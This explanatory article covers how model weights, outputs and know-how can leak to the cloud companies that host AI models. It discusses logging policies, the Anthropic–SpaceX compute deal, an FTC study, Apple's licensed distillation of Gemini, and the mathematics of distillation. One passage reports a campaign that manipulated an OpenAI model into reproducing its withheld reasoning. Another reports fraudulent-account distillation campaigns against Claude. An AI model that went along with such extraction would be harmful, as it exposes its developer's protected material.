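# Model capability leakage through cloud and compute providers

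## What does a developer hand over when it runs a model on someone else's machines?

Model capability leakage through cloud and compute providers occurs when an AI model's abilities, or the know-how behind them, pass to the company whose machines train or run the model, or through that company to someone else. It can happen because the firms that build the most capable models rent much of their computing power. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic depends on cloud providers that own the data centres and GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation) on which its Claude models run. Those providers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all develop their own models too.

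The company whose machines do the work is the host. The company that built the model and owns its secrets is the developer. A host could learn about a developer's model through three channels:

- Logged outputs are stored records of prompts and answers, and sometimes of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A competitor could train an imitation on them, a practice known as distillation.
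- Telemetry is measurements of the machines and the service, such as power draw, memory use, network traffic, timing and usage counts. It contains no text, though it may betray something about a model's size or design.
- Weights custody is physical or administrative control of the machines that store or run the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Whoever has the weights and the code to run them has the model.

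Outsiders have looked at pieces of the problem, among them a US competition inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

### One request through a hosted model

When a customer asks a hosted model to find the fault in a page of code, the prompt is encrypted as it crosses the internet, and a server in the data centre decrypts it. If the developer runs that server on rented machines, the developer's software controls the readable text in memory, and the host would have to access the rented machine's memory to see it. If the host runs the service, its own software receives the readable text in normal operation. Either way, the host can see when traffic arrived, which network address it came from and how much of it there was.

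Software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that each have a number. Anyone with the table that matches numbers to pieces can turn the tokens back into text, so they reveal as much as the prompt. Providers also keep a count of tokens for billing, which on its own reveals only the prompt's length.

*LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two phases of inference, the running of a trained language model. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, and the speed of the chips limits how fast it can go. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the limit is the speed of the memory. The machine stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it need not reprocess earlier text at every step. This cache grows in proportion to the length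 of the conversation and can take up tens of gigabytes for a single long session. Someone who could only measure the machines would see a burst of computation followed by steadier activity, and could estimate the lengths of the prompt and answer from that pattern. Someone with access to the memory could read the cache, which carries information about the customer's text.

At each step of decoding the model gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

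p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software picks one token, usually at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer involves 50 million scores. The customer normally sees few or none of them, but whoever controls the serving software could record them all.

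Each round of decoding also requires the chips to read the model's parameters from memory again, as Noor and colleagues point out. So the weights sit on the host's hardware for as long as the model is answering questions, and in ordinary operation they sit there unencrypted. Encryption protects a file on a disk or data on a cable, but the chips need the actual numbers to do arithmetic with them. (Engineers developed confidential computing, hardware that encrypts data even while a program uses it, to close this gap.)

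Finally, the software turns the tokens back into text, sends the answer and writes a log entry. A basic entry records the time, the account, the model version and the token counts. A fuller one also includes the prompt, the answer and the model's written reasoning, which developers often withhold from customers. Companies keep these logs for billing, debugging and catching misuse. The cache and the logits normally disappear soon after the answer is sent unless someone arranges to capture them, but a log can stay on disk for months.

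A host that controls the machines can do all of this, but some of it takes much more effort than the rest. The host collects power, temperature and network traffic readings from every tenant because it needs them to run the data centre. To read a tenant's memory, it must deliberately use administrator rights or physical access.

### The weights, and what training adds

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, defines weights as internal numerical values that training adjusts so that the model can recognise patterns in data. SpaceX, whose AI division develops the Grok models, expects its coming models to approach several trillion parameters. At one byte each, two trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fit on an ordinary disk or two.

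That file is small relative to what it costs to make. Kahn put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for research and future models at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. When research of this kind runs on a host's machines, it exposes more than inference does, because machines that train a model hold the training data, the training code and intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A competitor with all of that could learn how to build the next model as well as copy the current one.

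### Hosting arrangements

Developers place models on other companies' machines in four main ways. A developer may rent a cluster of machines, sometimes an entire data centre, and install its own software while the host maintains the power, network and hardware. In a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the host runs the developer's model and sells access to it under its own brand. A partner may license a copy to run in its own data centre for its own products, which roughly describes Microsoft's licence from OpenAI and Apple's access to Google's Gemini. A customer whose data must stay on site, such as a bank or a ministry, can have the model installed there.

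The table shows the usual division of control for each channel. Individual contracts shift it.

| Arrangement | Weights: who administers the machines | Weights: who holds the encryption keys | Logged outputs: who keeps them | Telemetry: who collects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cluster | Host runs the building, hardware and network; developer runs the software | Developer, for stored files | Developer | Host for power, network and hardware; developer for usage |
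| Managed model service | Host | Host, in most cases | Host or its customers, depending on settings | Host |
| Licensed copy in a partner's data centre | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| Installation on a customer's premises | Customer, or a contractor on site | Customer, or the supplier if the machine arrives sealed | Customer | Customer; usage counts may go back to the supplier |

A developer that rents a cluster can encrypt its stored weights with its own key, but the machine has to obtain that key to load the model. Encryption therefore protects the weights well if a disk is stolen, but does little to stop an administrator who controls the running machine from taking them. With a managed service, the developer may be unable to see the logs, in which case it has little way of noticing that somebody is collecting its model's answers in bulk.

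### Anthropic on SpaceX's clusters

The clearest case of a developer renting computing capacity from a rival dates from May 2026, when Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. The deal covered more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok, that February. Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold growth.

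By 1 June the deal had grown. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with reduced fees in May and June, for about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and a newer cluster, Colossus II. SpaceX owns and operates both clusters, and was training its own model, Grok-5, at Colossus II at the time. Either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The first version of SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), had no waiting period before that right began, but the June version added a three-month wait.

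The two companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares SpaceX's account with the one Anthropic filed in October. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, which it expected in December 2026. Neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, after which the 90-day notice period applies again.

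Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Since inference needs the weights in memory, copies of at least some Claude models must be on hardware that SpaceX owns. SpaceX could also collect the physical telemetry. In leases of this type, the tenant usually runs the software, so SpaceX probably does not keep logs of conversations. According to SpaceX's summary of the agreements, Anthropic retains its rights in its content, its models and related data. The summary does not specify what SpaceX's staff may measure or see.

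The exit terms also affect the risk of leakage. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Machines that run Claude in one quarter could be training Grok in the next, so Anthropic has to be certain that it has erased everything before it returns them. But SpaceX would risk a great deal by abusing its position, because a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

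SpaceX is one of several companies that host Anthropic. Kahn counted at least $389.9 billion in combined commitments to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, and also reported deals with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic's amended filing put its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Google, which also hosts Anthropic, rents computing power from SpaceX under an agreement to pay $920 million a month until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026).

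OpenAI has treated SpaceX with more suspicion than Anthropic has. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would respect its terms of service (Slashdot, *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor*, 2026, citing Reuters). The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* attributes the distrust to alleged past breaches of contract by X and xAI. Cursor used OpenAI's models as a customer, so OpenAI was risking its outputs, whereas Anthropic has put its weights on SpaceX's machines.

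### Four kinds of leak

A contract may authorise a host to learn from its tenant. Under SpaceX's earlier agreement with Cursor, from April 2026, SpaceX would supply computing capacity and the two would work on models together. SpaceX told investors that it expected data from Cursor's users, including their prompts and software design decisions, to improve the training of Grok. In such cases, the developer's protection lies in reading the terms before it signs, because a loosely worded right to use data for "improving services" could give away more than the developer intended.

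Unauthorised use begins when the host, as a company, goes beyond those terms, for instance by passing a tenant's logs to its own model-training team. The boundary can be hard to enforce even inside one corporate group. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for that purpose. The investigation alone doesn't establish that it did, and the case concerns Cursor's data rather than a tenant's model weights.

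A June 2026 article by the journalist 董, *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元*, relays a report by The Information that xAI had spent months training a coding model on Claude's answers. Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January, but some xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts. xAI also reportedly reached Anthropic's models through an intermediary, Blackbox AI, as late as mid-May, after Anthropic had announced the Colossus deal. If the report's anonymous sources are right, this is evidence of motive, since SpaceX's AI division wanted Claude's outputs badly enough to evade a ban. But the reported routes were customer accounts and an intermediary, not the machines that Anthropic rents, so the episode is not evidence that SpaceX has misused its position as host.

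Theft by an employee is different because the host is a victim too. A technician or administrator with legitimate access can copy weights or logs to sell or take to a new employer, and management may never find out. Limiting what each person can access and recording who accessed it protects against this better than the host's promise not to look at its tenant's data, which does little to stop someone prepared to break the law.

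Large hosts are attractive targets for outside attackers, since one intrusion could expose several developers' models. The attacker may also be a paying customer. Noor and colleagues warn that when tenants share memory on the same machines, one tenant's prompts can leak to another. Renting a whole cluster removes most other tenants, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who gains control of the host's administrative systems.

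## What do hosts see and keep, and have they used it?

Hosts publish logging rules for their managed model services, mainly because customers such as banks want to know who can read their prompts. The rules also show roughly how much of a developer's output a host collects. Amazon and Google keep nothing by default from many of the outside models they sell, but they store every prompt and answer from some of the most capable ones for up to 30 days. Much less evidence exists about what hosts have done with developers' outputs, and the best of it comes from a US government study of documents up to September 2024.

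### Default logging

The table gives the defaults for some of the main models from outside developers.

| Service | Models | What the host stores | For how long | Who at the host may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – | – |
| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's closed models | Prompts and answers that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | Automated analysis |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Amazon's reviewers |
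| Google's Agent Platform | Most partner models | Nothing | – | – |
| Google's Agent Platform | Claude Fable and Mythos; OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Authorised employees, for flagged prompts |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | OpenAI's models | All prompts and answers (as of September 2024) | Up to 30 days (as of September 2024) | Microsoft staff, unless the customer has an exemption |

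*Data retention*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the retention modes that Bedrock customers can choose. In the strictest mode, called zero data retention, AWS's machines still process prompts and answers but don't write them to lasting storage. If a customer in this mode calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error.

AWS says Bedrock has "zero operator access", a design meant to keep AWS staff out of customers' data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the exceptions, which include the Fable models. There, AWS limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but in its retention guide it reserves the right to review any Fable request.

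Google's equivalent of Bedrock is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for other developers' models, except those it designates "Advanced AI". It logs all traffic from these, including OpenAI's Astra models, and customers cannot encrypt the logs with their own keys. Amazon, by contrast, stores only the Astra traffic that its classifier flags.

Anthropic decides which Bedrock customers are eligible for zero retention on Claude models that otherwise require storage. Google's customers also need approval from the model's developer for an exemption.

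Some features also store text for the customer's convenience. Google's Interactions API saves prompts, answers and the state of a conversation unless the customer turns this off, so that the conversation can resume later. Google can also keep the key-value cache for its own Gemini models in persistent storage for up to 24 hours. This exposes no other developer's secrets, but it shows that a host can routinely store this intermediate data.

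Microsoft's practice is less clear. Microsoft discloses that its staff analyse prompts and answers from OpenAI's models for harmful content and signs of misuse. Customers who meet its criteria can apply to opt out of human review. Until at least September 2024, its privacy page also stated that all prompts and generated content were stored for 30 days. That sentence was gone by February 2025. A customer on Microsoft's help forum pointed out the removal and searched for a replacement but found none (Simon, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

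According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Claude runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, the party that handles customers' data on their behalf. This arrangement is closer to renting a cluster than to the usual managed service. For many other models in its catalogue, Microsoft manages both the hosting and the interface that customers call.

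Google promises not to train or fine-tune any model on a customer's data without that customer's permission or instruction. The promise, made in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, covers every managed model on the platform. Amazon and Microsoft had made similar promises about their own services by 2025.

These promises protect a developer only indirectly, because the hosts make them to customers. Under Google's wording, the customer can waive the restriction without the developer's consent. A developer that wants to stop a host from training on its model's answers therefore needs its own term in the hosting contract. The promises also concern prompts and answers, so they do little to restrict what a host can learn from usage counts.

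### The retention rule for Claude Fable

Anthropic caused the largest recent increase in what hosts keep. On 9 June 2026 it began to require that all prompts and outputs from its most capable models be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule first applied to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. *Covered Models* now also lists versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both, the latest added on 9 November. Anthropic wants the logs to detect misuse spread over many requests. It says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

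According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers at launch had to accept a mode that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, whereas data from every earlier Bedrock model had stayed inside AWS. AWS's launch announcement described the mode in the same way.

By October, AWS had labelled the sharing mode "legacy" and had stopped sending any content to developers. AWS now stores the Fable logs itself, and its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires.

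The documentation for Google's platform is less consistent. Anthropic's help page says that retained data from Google's platform is kept in Google Cloud. Google's abuse monitoring page says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the logs inside Google's systems, and Google says that model providers run such tools. But neither company explains the arrangement clearly enough to confirm this.

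AWS used to keep no archive of Claude's answers on Bedrock for most purposes. It now keeps a rolling month of customers' prompts to Fable 5 and 5.1 and the models' replies, except for exempt customers' traffic. This matters for capability leakage because Amazon builds competing models. Anthropic does not receive the logs, so it cannot check them for bulk collection. The companies describe the contents only as prompts and outputs, so it is unclear whether the logs include any reasoning that Claude does not show to customers. If they do, they would be considerably more useful for training an imitation.

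Customers worried instead that Anthropic would see their data. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The article relayed press reports that Anthropic could keep some material for up to two years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the retention problem among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult third quarter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

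In September, Anthropic announced a remedy called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which a customer can keep the monitoring logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while automated systems look for misuse. This would take the logs out of the host's own store. They could still sit on the host's hardware, since the storage services Anthropic names belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the host would need the customer's key to read a stored file. In the meantime, eligible customers have zero retention, which on Bedrock lasts until 31 December 2026.

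### What US investigators found

A policy page is a host's own account of its conduct. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) provides evidence from inside the companies. It is a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. The report examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. In each, the cloud company had invested in the developer, and the developer had committed to spend heavily on that company's cloud.

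In January 2024 the FTC ordered all five companies to supply their agreements, explain the strategic reasons for them and hand over analyses written for senior managers. It used a legal power that lets it compel companies to provide such information without accusing them of anything. The companies provided information until September 2024, and in January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 to let FTC staff publish the findings.

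At least one host had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The host wrote internally that the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge what high-quality training data was worth. Another host was interested in obtaining its partner's data directly. At least one developer also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its host's products.

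Besides outputs, several partnerships gave hosts access to some of the developer's core technology, which FTC staff defined as including models, training methods and source code. In some cases the host could test or commercialise what it received. Early in one partnership, a host listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Insights about it would help a competitor build its next model more than a collection of outputs would.

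Some hosts said openly that they wanted to learn from their partnerships. One called its partnerships a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another wrote that partnering would let it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". But at least one host also saw its partnership as a substitute for building its own models, and its executives agreed that paying for both made little sense. Such a host has less reason to copy its tenant, at least until its strategy changes.

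Employees also carried knowledge between the companies. At least one partnership let employees join the other company's teams, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. Encrypting every log would not stop a developer from losing know-how this way, because an engineer who has helped speed up a model remembers how it was done.

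The hosts also learned about the developers' businesses. At least one could see how many customers bought its partner's interface directly from the partner, and one followed weekly revenue trends. A host called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure" and expected it to help with planning chips, networks and data centres.

A host that runs a managed model service gets similar information about developers it has never invested in. At least one host compared how often customers used its own models and other companies' models, and based business decisions on the comparison. The FTC's staff left open whether hosts copied the types of model that sold well. A competitor can't reproduce a model from usage figures, but it could use them to decide which model to build, and at what size and price.

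At least some people inside these companies recognised the danger. One respondent's document described the risk of hosts "cloning" their partners' research, and one host noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

### How much the study proves

The FTC's staff reported that a host planned to train on its partner's outputs, but not whether it did so or how it got the outputs. The host may have queried the model itself under a licence, or it may have collected answers that the model gave to paying customers. Only the second would involve mining its service logs, so the finding does not show that a host took its partner's outputs from logs.

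Readers also cannot tell which company did what, because the FTC removed names to protect confidential information. Its usual phrase, "at least one", could mean one host or all three. The quotations about bridges and crystal balls may come from different companies, so together they do not establish that a single host planned to copy its tenant.

The partnerships permitted much of the access to technology and information that the FTC's staff described. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They reported no breach of contract, but this is limited reassurance because the FTC's orders covered agreements, strategy documents and management analyses, and not records of who had opened logs or administered machines, which is where an investigator would look for unauthorised copying.

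In a blog post published with the study, FTC staff asked how hosts share information between their cloud teams, their investment divisions and the teams that build AI models. The study did not answer that question. If a cloud team sees a tenant's outputs for legitimate reasons, the developer's protection depends on whether colleagues who train models can get them too.

Two of the five commissioners who approved publication objected to part of the contents. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed the evidence from company documents but dissented from Section 5, on the partnerships' possible effects. He considered that section speculation because the study had been quick and narrow, and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not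 control AI innovators to weaken a competitive threat.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns about Section 5 but thought the study gave the public a more detailed picture of these partnerships than it had before. She suggested a different question for future work, whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

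Their objection does not affect the finding on outputs, which is in Section 4. The passages about "cloning" and about comparing the use of different models are in Section 5, but their quotations come from the companies' own files, so the dissent counts more against the staff's suggestions about future competition than against the quotations. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman later that month. In August, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, still called the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

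Microsoft defended its partnership in general terms. Deputy general counsel Rima Alaily told Bloomberg that it had "enabled one of the most successful AI startups in the world" and set off a wave of investment, according to PYMNTS. When the inquiry opened a year earlier, chief executive Satya Nadella had argued that partnerships were one way to create competition against companies that build everything themselves, Fortune (2024) reported. Both were responding to the charge that partnerships reduce competition, and neither statement addresses whether a host should train on its partner's outputs.

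### Apple's licence to learn from Gemini

A developer may also sell this kind of access. In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had complete access to Google's Gemini model in Apple's own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models, some for specific tasks and others small enough to run on Apple's devices. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge of the agreement. Earlier reporting had established only that Apple could adjust how a version of Gemini responded.

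Apple is the host in this arrangement and Google is the developer. According to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, Apple distills Gemini with Google's consent by training a smaller model on Gemini's answers and written reasoning. The Decoder compares this to what Chinese AI companies have allegedly done in secret, except that Apple pays.

The agreement gives Apple more material from Gemini than a typical customer could collect. A customer trying to imitate Gemini would have to send it many questions without attracting attention, and would probably see only part of its reasoning. Apple can generate as much material as its own machines allow. A separate Apple team is still building the company's own models, so what Apple learns about Gemini's behaviour could be useful beyond the small models the licence covers. The public reports do not reveal whether Google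 has restricted this wider use.

Google presumably knew what it was giving up and could set a price for it, while a developer whose host secretly trained on its logs would have no chance to do either. The training could look much the same in both cases, so an investigator with evidence that a host had distilled a tenant's model would also need to see the contract to establish wrongdoing.

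## How much of a model can be rebuilt from its logged outputs?

A host could probably copy many of the skills of a developer's model, particularly in mathematics and coding, by training its own model on a large log of the original's outputs, but the new model would be unlikely to equal the original. Unlike Apple, which licenses Gemini, a host that only keeps logs is limited to what its customers asked. How much it could learn depends on the training method, whether the log includes the original model's reasoning, and how much further training the host does itself.

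### How distillation works

Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The simplest method needs only text. An engineer takes a prompt and the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. The quantity to reduce is called the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in an answer of n tokens, y_<t is the part of the answer before it, and p_S is the student's probability. The teacher's token adds 0.01 to the sum if the student already gave it a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 0.01, so the student learns most from tokens it didn't expect.

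Text records only the token that the teacher picked. Suppose a teacher is partway through a sentence about a prescription, and gives "twice" a probability of 60%, "once" 30% and "three" 10%. The log might show only "twice". A student that can see all three probabilities also learns that "once" was a reasonable alternative. To train it this way, an engineer minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

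KL(T ‖ S) = Σ_a p_T(a) log [p_T(a) / p_S(a)]

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary and equals zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as the target. This is equivalent for training the student, because the two formulas differ only by a term that the student can't change.

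A log of plain text can still help rebuild a model. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a model-training service, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher model's probabilities. With enough samples, training on the text therefore approaches the same result as training on the probabilities themselves.

Both methods share a weakness, which is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it may make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and then it has to continue from a position it has never seen. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write its own answers while the teacher scores them. The usual formula is the KL divergence in the other direction:

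KL(S ‖ T) = E_{y~S} [log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_T(y_t | x, y_<t)]

E is an average over answers that the student generated. A token to which the student gave a high probability and the teacher a low one brings a large penalty, which identifies where the student went wrong. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version, which also requires the least compute. In this version, the teacher generates no text. It processes the student's answer once and returns probabilities only for the tokens that the student picked.

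| Method | What it needs from the teacher | Is a passive log enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Prompts and answers | Yes |
| Matching full probabilities | A probability for every possible token at each step | Only if the host recorded the scores as well as the text |
| On-policy distillation | Scores for the student's own attempts | No, it needs live access to the teacher |

Hosts have a practical reason not to record every score. At two bytes each, the 50 million scores behind a 500-token answer take up 100 megabytes, so 10 million such answers a day would fill a petabyte of storage daily. Keeping only the 20 highest scores at each step would take up a tiny fraction of that. (Scores can also reveal some of a model's parameters, which is a separate problem.)

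A host that runs a managed model service has the live teacher model on its own machines. It could use the teacher to write new answers or score a student model's attempts, without the fake accounts that an outside competitor needs. But the host would then be running a tenant's model for the host's own purposes, which is a more deliberate act than reading a log.

### Campaigns by customers

The best-documented attempts to distill closed models came from customers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to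 guide the training of another model.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, far more than a short chat.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory on distillation (2026) alleges that the six companies now accused extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The advisory is less convincing about how the outputs contributed to particular models. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out in January 2025, months before either was released.

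The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Lambert had argued in August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had influenced K3. He also thought that DeepSeek's samples were too few to have had a substantial effect.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that month, describes a different kind of campaign, first observed in early July, that sought to extract the reasoning OpenAI withholds from customers. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model so that it reproduced the protected text. They didn't break the encryption or get into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation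 attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included distillation attacks from seven China-based labs, and Anthropic linked the largest attack to Alibaba, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

These reports show that competitors went to considerable trouble to get closed models' outputs, but not how much the outputs helped. CNAS argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for so many capable companies to persist if distillation weren't helping them. That is reasonable, but it gives little indication of how large the benefit is. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders lack the materials to do this.

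A host wouldn't need to hide behind thousands of accounts, and it could collect answers faster than any of these companies did. But a host that only reads logs can't choose the prompts or which model they go to. Anthropic found that the distillers' prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

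The host may, however, already have some of the distillers' work in its logs. Anthropic says the networks of fraudulent accounts spread their requests across its own service and other companies' cloud platforms. If a distiller sent carefully designed prompts to Claude through a managed service that stores text, the host would have both the prompts and the answers.

### How performance grows with data

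According to Thinking Machines, an early paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), found that a student model can learn its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

DeepSeek had much more success in January 2025, when it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, its reasoning model. Most of the samples included R1's written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four of these smaller models, which DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The comparison uses AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a set of mathematics problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

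| Model | Parameters in use for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came within ten points of R1 on MATH, AIME and GPQA. The smallest did fairly well on MATH but scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA. According to Epoch AI, this kind of distillation takes about 4 billion tokens, a small fraction of what the campaigns against Claude collected.

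These results could overstate how well distillation works, because they come from tests that suit it. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Over a wider range of tasks, it guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and it calls the evidence patchy. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

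Thinking Machines measured how a student model improves with more training text. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on reasoning and answers from a larger model. After 400,000 prompts, the student scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. Beyond the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The company extrapolated this trend to estimate that the student would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, which means each doubling of the data would add a little over four points.

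The student needed far fewer prompts when it had live access to a teacher. Improving from 60% to 70% took about 77,000 prompts with on-policy distillation, compared with an estimated 1.6 million with ready-made answers. Thinking Machines estimated that on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the ready-made answers already existed. A host that has only a log would have to use the slower method of training on ready-made answers.

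Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation during pretraining, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They could predict a student's error from its size, the number of tokens it learned from and the teacher's error. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training up to a limit that grew with the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well.

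They also found that distillation makes most sense if the teacher already exists or is needed for other purposes. For a host, the teacher already exists, because the developer has paid to train it. But the students in these experiments learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the results don't directly predict what a host could do with plain text.

As a teacher model improves, it becomes harder for a student model to imitate, and the student eventually gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a strong teacher's reasoning may be too long or complex for a small student to learn from.

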